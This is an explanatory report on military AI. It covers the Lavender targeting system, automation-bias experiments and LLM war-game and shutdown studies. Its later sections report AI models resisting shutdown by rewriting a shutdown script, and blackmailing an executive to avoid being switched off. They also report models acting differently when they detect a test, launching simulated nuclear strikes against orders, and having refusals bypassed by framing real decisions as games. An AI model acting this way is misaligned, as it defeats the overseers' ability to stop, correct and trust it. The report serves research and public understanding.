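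Such a system starts with people whom intelligence officers already consider members, finds features they share, and scores everyone else on how closely they match. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave examples of useful features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. The score is a statistical estimate, and somebody still has to decide how high it must be before the army treats a person as a target. According to Abraham's sources, the number of names changed depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

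About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved the system for wide use. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone, and the sources said they were in effect told to treat its output as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

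If the system was 90 percent accurate across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. At 20 seconds a name, a single officer could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The investigation does not establish how many of the 37,000 people marked were attacked by the army.

The test's main weakness was probably what it counted as a correct answer, rather than the size of its sample. With 300 names, a result of 90 percent would normally be accurate to within three or four percentage points. The officers reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. Under the laws of war, a member of the armed wing is generally a lawful target, but an ambulance driver on the same payroll is not.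 A system could therefore do well on the army's test and still mark many people whom the army had no right to attack.

The test result also depends on the army's cutoff score. Suppose the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 500 errors, and a list of 37,000 includes 3,700. The extra 27,000 names then contain 3,200 errors, more than twice the error rate of the first group. If commanders lower the cutoff again because they want more targets, they can learn little from the old test about the accuracy of the new list.

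The sources also said that Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that the target was male would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

Two policies that did not come from Lavender made its errors deadlier. The sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant during the first weeks, and often bombed the men at home, where they were easier to find. A separate tracking system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man entered his house, but he had sometimes left by the time the bomb fell.

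One of the officers defended the statistical approach in terms close to Arkin's. Everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted the approach more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Arkin expected a machine without anger to hold its fire more often, whereas by this officer's account, using an unemotional machine made it easier for angry people to go on killing.

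### The denial, and what has come out since

The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described what Abraham called a system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

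The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture recorded at Tel Aviv University in 2023, which The Guardian reported on after the investigation appeared. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described how the unit had used machine learning during the fighting of May 2021 to find other Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions, which fits the military's account better than Abraham's.

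In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike on a wide range of militants. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack. This supports what Abraham's sources said about the limits on civilian harm, but not what they said about Lavender's error rate or the 20-second reviews. The army has not published its test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The six officers may be right about their own units but not about the whole army, and written rules that require independent checks do not show how officers behaved when hundreds of names were waiting.

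### Three ways to lose the evidence

| Case | What the software did | What people did | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Recommended a site that a database wrongly listed as military | Left the record uncorrected and approved the strike; some expected a warning | Satellite images confirm the school; unnamed officials describe Maven's role |
| Cargo ship | Invented a finding about the cargo | Put it in a formal report and prepared to board before checking | Four unnamed sources, through one news organisation |
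| Lavender | Scored people by resemblance to known militants | Set the threshold and reportedly approved names in seconds | Six unnamed officers; a lecture supports the existence of such a tool; the army denies much of the rest |

At Minab, reviewers needed to know how old the record was and that an analyst had questioned it. The commanders who prepared to board the ship needed to know that a chatbot had written the finding. In Gaza, officers knew that the names came from a machine. But once a score had become a target, it reportedly made little difference whether the evidence was strong or barely sufficient.

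No single technical improvement would have prevented all of these failures. An up-to-date database would have saved the school, but the analyst's chatbot already had good intelligence and still gave a false answer. A better language model might have given the right answer about the ship and could also have found the school online, but it would not have stopped Israeli commanders from choosing a lower threshold or accepting more civilian deaths.

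Time pressure partly explains why people relied on machines in these cases, but it came from a different source than in the air-defence accidents. The Patriot crews had only seconds because they believed a missile was about to hit them. By contrast, the school at Minab had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years, a cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere, and a low-ranking militant asleep at home is seldom an immediate threat. The hurry at Minab came from the plan of attack. In Gaza, according to the officers, it came from commanders who kept asking for more targets. Experiments on operators can test more carefully why people rely on machines in this way.

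## Do operators trust machines too much?

Operators tend to trust a machine too much when it is usually right, its output takes effort to check, and they are busy with other tasks. In other conditions, they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Laboratory studies of pilots and students have mostly found too much trust, while some recent experiments with military personnel have found too little.

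People who rely too heavily on a machine make two kinds of errors. In an *error of omission*, the machine raises no alarm, so the person does nothing. In an *error of commission*, the machine gives a wrong recommendation and the person follows it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission. At Minab, the staff who assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven raised no alarm made an error of omission.

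Errors of omission are harder to catch, as with the missile that the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to track. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a related problem, in which software determines which options commanders see before they start weighing them. A commander might carefully compare three proposed strikes without learning that the software had left out a fourth option, such as watching the building for another day.

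### An aid that made people miss more

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The students knew the gauges were always right. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action.

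When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students relying on the gauges alone for the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Experienced operators can also trust machines too much. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had tested airline pilots in a simulator. A false warning of an engine fire appeared while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots who saw the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not appeared in the simulator. Crews may have similar false memories after a real accident, so a crew's claim that it checked the machine's output needs support from recorded data.

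### Why attention drifts

One cause is that people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a mostly accurate target list for the few bad targets has a similar task.

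People may supervise a machine less attentively when it is more reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people several flight tasks and an automated system that monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. When the engines were their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a later review, which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

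A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its operator becomes complacent. Suppose a program gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong and an alert operator catches 80 of them, so 20 errors remain. An improved version gets ten wrong and a complacent operator catches only three, so seven remain.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and explained over-trust mainly by how operators divide their attention. An operator with several jobs gives the least attention to the one the machine seems to be doing well. This is sensible up to a point, since a reliable gauge needs fewer checks than one that fails every day. It becomes complacency when the operator checks the machine less often than its reliability justifies.

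Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs mostly when people have several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affected experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. In some experiments, people looked directly at the information that contradicted the machine and still did what it recommended. Officers who are required to open the file before approving a target may therefore still follow the machine's recommendation when the file contradicts it.

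### Friend or enemy, with advice

Until recently, few experiments on automation bias used military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. Parts of the aircraft were hidden, more so in the last five rounds. The person gave an answer, usually received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could then keep the first answer or switch. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested.

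The researchers had predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, because they knew enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. The results fit this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after an algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most.

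These figures measure willingness to switch, which differs from automation bias because some people who switched were correcting a mistake. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence that knowledge helped. Among them, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

People also switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder, faster rounds. Those who got every practice round right switched after an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every one wrong. Both differences make sense, since advice is more useful to people who cannot see the aircraft properly or are bad at the task. But time pressure also makes the advice harder to check, so an operator in a hurry is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

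### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey respondents.

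Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have been misled. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some of the public's switching may have been reasonable. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

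Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and call this algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the algorithm. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, and the totals suggest that the count includes people who had given the same answer from the start. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received an algorithm's advice in about 44 percent of them, which gives about 519 rounds regardless of their first answers, and the analysis covers 516. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept an answer simply because they were confident in it.

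The cadets' attention to the adviser's record is a clearer sign of good judgement. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it can't show that military education explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so the cadets had more time to get used to AI. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless credits military education in its headline. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative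 of the average military right now".

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more reliance on bad advice. They ran one experiment with 135 students and another with 423 American adults online. None of the participants was recruited as a soldier. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously.

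In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said when introducing itself that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually could not process them, and it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

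| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept about 98 percent of their answers and became more confident in them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

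Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, given what people believed. Suppose a participant is 55 percent sure that she saw the enemy symbol, and assumes that the robot is right three quarters of the time. The chance that she is right and the robot is wrong is 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.14, and the chance of the reverse is 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.34. So if the robot disagrees with her, it is more than twice as likely as she is to be right, and she should switch. Her mistake would be to assume that the robot is so accurate without having seen any evidence. The online participants did rate the robot's ability well above their own, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9.

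Participants also could not check their answers, because the symbol had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. This difference may explain part of the gap between the results, and it suggests that operators need to see the underlying evidence when they review a recommendation. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot had more difficulty persuading them to kill than to hold fire. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that researchers should repeat the work with trained people.

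### Officers who preferred a human source

The largest experiment with military personnel suggests that operators do not trust machines too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.

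The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that lawyers and ethicists have rarely tested the claim that soldiers will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but have repeated it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also cautions that his result comes from a single study.

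The result is good evidence that officers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's errors. If officers approved 90 percent of a colleague's proposals and 80 percent of the software's without looking closely at either, they would show a clear preference for the human source, but most of the software's bad proposals could still get through. Lower approval isn't necessarily a mistake either, since under the law officers are expected to demand better evidence before a strike that could kill many civilians.

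Israeli officers, by contrast, described approving Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Even if the reports were right, they would not contradict the experiment, because officers in an experiment have no commander demanding more targets. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

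Other military research also suggests that people may sometimes ignore an AI tool's information entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre reports this result from simulations that tracked what people did when they had to make moral decisions about lethal force. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice, participants often questioned a robot's authority even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

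### When distrust is the mistake

Algorithm aversion got its name from a series of experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In some of them, people could earn money for accurately predicting how well business students would do. They had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own or another person's. People who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it because they had seen it make mistakes, even though its forecasts were better than the humans'. They forgave similar or larger mistakes by humans more easily.

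People can therefore swing from too much trust to too little. They may stop checking a system they have never seen fail, then ignore it when it is right because they have just seen it fail. Something like this happened to the Patriot officers near Karbala, who fired on a missile that did not exist and, a day later, refused to believe a screen showing 15 more. They were right to distrust the screen, but doing so would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

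In some jobs, the person should not intervene in the machine's work. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than a pilot can, and corrections by the pilot make a crash more likely. In its manual, the Navy tells pilots to try to stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch.

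Kahn concludes that putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. The carrier example supports her, but it is unusually favourable to the machine because engineers can measure what makes a good takeoff and test it thousands of times. An intelligence officer may never find out whether a man on a target list was a militant, so nobody can use the same method to establish that targeting software deserves as much trust.

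### Why accident inquiries find more trust

Accident inquiries often blame operators for trusting a machine too much, while in several experiments people resisted its advice. Both findings can be right, partly because the situations differ. Participants in an experiment usually make ten or twelve decisions in a few minutes and know they are being tested. A missile crew may watch a screen for months while the system is nearly always right. In the aircraft and missile experiments, the advice was random, so people had no long run of good results to make them complacent.

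Experiments also tend to study errors of commission, because it is easy to give someone bad advice and see whether they take it. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test errors of omission, so their low figure for cadets does not show whether the same cadets would notice a missile the software had dropped or an outdated record it had failed to flag.

Working with a machine for a while may also change how people judge without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes image classification experiments in which people who had received biased advice from an AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The errors did not become less frequent as people continued alone. The tasks were not military, but the result is a reason to doubt that an officer who has used a targeting program for a year could check it independently.

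Inquiries are also biased, because investigators see mainly failures. Suppose crews accept a machine's classification without checking it 10,000 times, and it is wrong ten times. Investigators who examine the ten resulting accidents will find unchecked trust in every one, but they would have found the same behaviour in the other 9,990 cases, where it saved time and did no harm. The accidents can show that a check was missing, but not that crews trusted the machine more than its record justified.

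Too much distrust is harder to see than too much trust. If an officer wrongly removes a real weapons depot from a target list, nothing is destroyed and there is probably no inquiry. Air defence is a partial exception, since a missile that a crew wrongly ignores may hit something. Kahn and colleagues call the Vincennes case an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the Navy's investigators found that the crew had misread the data, which is different from distrusting the machine.

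### What a careful reviewer is worth

How much operators' trust in machines matters depends on how many mistakes a reviewer catches and how many correct proposals the reviewer rejects. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong targets leaves 10, while a hurried reviewer who catches 20 percent leaves 80. The army with the hurried reviewer therefore attacks eight times as many wrong targets, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

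Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. The careful reviewer might reject 10 percent of them and the hurried one 2 percent. The table also includes a reviewer who approves everything and one who distrusts the software so much that he rejects half of its proposals at random.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
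| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Hurried | 80 | 18 | 8.3% |
| Careful | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The last reviewer halves the number of wrong attacks only because he halves the number of all attacks, so his list is no more accurate than one that nobody reviewed. Distrust improves a list only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong proposals than of the correct ones. This may be why detailed information mattered so much in the Israeli experiment.

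The careful reviewer prevents 70 more wrong attacks than the hurried one but loses 72 more correct targets. The value of that tradeoff depends on the target. Careful review is clearly better when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. Losing a correct target then does little harm, because an analyst can collect more evidence and propose it again, whereas attacking the wrong building may kill a family.

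For a missile-defence battery, however, careful review can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the 900 correct proposals are incoming missiles that would each kill ten people on average, and the 100 wrong ones are friendly aircraft with two people aboard. The careful reviewer saves 140 people in aircraft but loses 720 on the ground. In practice, an attack of that size would not come with so many friendly aircraft in the way, and a crew facing only a few missiles would have more to gain from checking.

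Careful review also takes time. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds perhaps 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could propose 50 a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, two or three people working eight-hour shifts could check 50 proposals a day. Checking 1,000 a day would take about 333 hours of work, or 42 people, though at 20 seconds each one person could finish in under six hours. If the army kept the same two or three people when the software started proposing 1,000 a day, they would have about a minute for each proposal, however sceptical they were of machines.

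## How do AI models behave when given military decisions or told they will be shut down?

The chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo in the spring of 2026 only answered an analyst's question. Researchers have also run experiments in which language models make the decisions, either as the leader of a country in a crisis or as an agent that receives information that it is about to be switched off. The models have often escalated the crises, and some have resisted shutdown. But these were simulations, and the models' behaviour changes a lot with the wording of their instructions.

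A language model learns from huge amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. They don't write its response to a crisis the way engineers wrote the Patriot's rules for classifying targets, which investigators could study after an accident. To find out what the model will do in a given situation, developers mostly have to try it.

### Eight countries for fourteen days

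In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. Some games started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

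All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. The countries in the game built up arms against one another and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no model reduced the level of conflict over the course of a game. Still, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The danger came from rare, sudden moves, which a short trial could easily miss.

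Rivera and colleagues did not compare the models with human players, but Max Lamparth and colleagues did in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave language models and 214 national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear option. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers were affected by changes to the scenario. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what a model had them do.

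### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London used newer models and a more detailed game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

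At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. The table gives the results for the 14 times each model led a country.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
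| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 329 turns, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other side backed down only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games where the side behind at the deadline would lose for good, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could have concluded that it was cautious.

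The rules of the game partly explain these results, because they gave a player trying to win good reason to escalate. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but the number of people killed did not decide who won.

Payne also built accidents into the games, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. These accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how much the accidents influenced the headlines about the study.

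Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident. At 10 percent, a game with 20 such actions would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Real crises have accidents too, as Petrov's false alarm showed, but nobody knows how often an accident makes a real attack larger than its commander intended, so we can't use the game to estimate how likely an accidental nuclear war is.

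The 95 percent figure is also the share of games, not decisions, that included a nuclear strike. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one. A model that decided against a nuclear strike nine times out of ten could therefore still produce Payne's result.

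### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which counts single answers, found much lower rates. The researchers put nuclear-policy questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision software.

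Half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend not escalating. Random choice would have produced a nuclear option 40 percent of the time, so all eight models chose them less often than chance.

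When the researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

The language of the question can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report on nine models playing a game in which only the models' side has nuclear weapons and the enemy cannot retaliate. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

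In the same experiment, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore understate how careful the models are with questions that look real. But it may also be easy to get around their refusals by calling a real decision a game.

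### What an army can learn from these games

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a war game between models shows how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. Military planners use war games to study human judgement, and they question the players afterwards about why they chose as they did. Payne would agree with much of this, since he describes his subject as machine psychology.

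Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the published material would therefore learn from a one-sided record. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that nobody can be certain how models weigh their training material.

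Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show that the models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic simulations are still scarce. Lamparth's comparison is therefore valuable, but it used a different crisis and older models than Payne's games did.

Armies are also more likely to use a language model as an adviser than as a head of state. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* uses the example of US European Command giving a model data about Russian troop movements and asking how to deter an attack. For that job, the low agreement between repeated answers is probably more relevant than the number of simulated nuclear wars. A staff officer who asks only once gets a confident recommendation and has no way to see that asking again might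 have produced a different one.

### Why a machine without fear might resist shutdown

Armies need to know whether a model stops when told, as well as how well it decides. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

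In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A system therefore does not need fear or anger to ignore an order to stop. Even Arkin's robot, which need not protect itself, could do so to complete its mission.

Suppose a drone's software earns one point for every bridge it photographs. The drone has photographed six of ten bridges when its operator orders it to shut down. It keeps six points if it obeys, but it can get ten if it ignores the order. If the designers deducted five points for ignoring an order, the drone would end up with five, so obeying would be the better choice. But if the mission had 20 bridges, ignoring the order would still be worth 15 points. The deduction has to be larger than anything the drone could still gain by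 carrying on.

Omohundro's argument applies most clearly to software that tries to maximise a score like this one. A language model doesn't necessarily work that way, so whether it resists shutdown has to be tested experimentally.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

The best-known story about a disobedient military AI is false. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when he told it not to attack a site. After further training taught it not to kill him, it destroyed the tower that relayed his orders.

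News outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run, even as a simulation. The story therefore illustrates Omohundro's argument well but isn't evidence for it.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

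In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by rewriting the script. In some versions of the test, models resisted up to 97 percent of the time.

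Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown, but not in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that telling models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent for its o3, but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4. Most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. According to the paper, the tests also probably show little about situations where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear.

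One explanation is that the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Training rewards models for finishing tasks, so some may have put the maths first without having any general tendency to preserve themselves. The cause matters to a researcher trying to fix the behaviour, but less to the operator of a weapon, because a weapon that ignored 2 percent of orders to stop would do so just as often whatever the reason.

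### The blackmail experiments

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

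The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways of avoiding shutdown, and they made the affair hard to miss by placing it among a small number of emails. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

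Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised this type of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and less language that attributes human motives to models. This is good advice for interpreting the blackmail results, although the models did write the emails.

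Newer models have done better, but the improvement is hard to interpret. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in this scenario, because it is too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently when it does not, which would also be a problem for armies that relied on test results to approve a model for combat.

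### "Desperate" and "calm"

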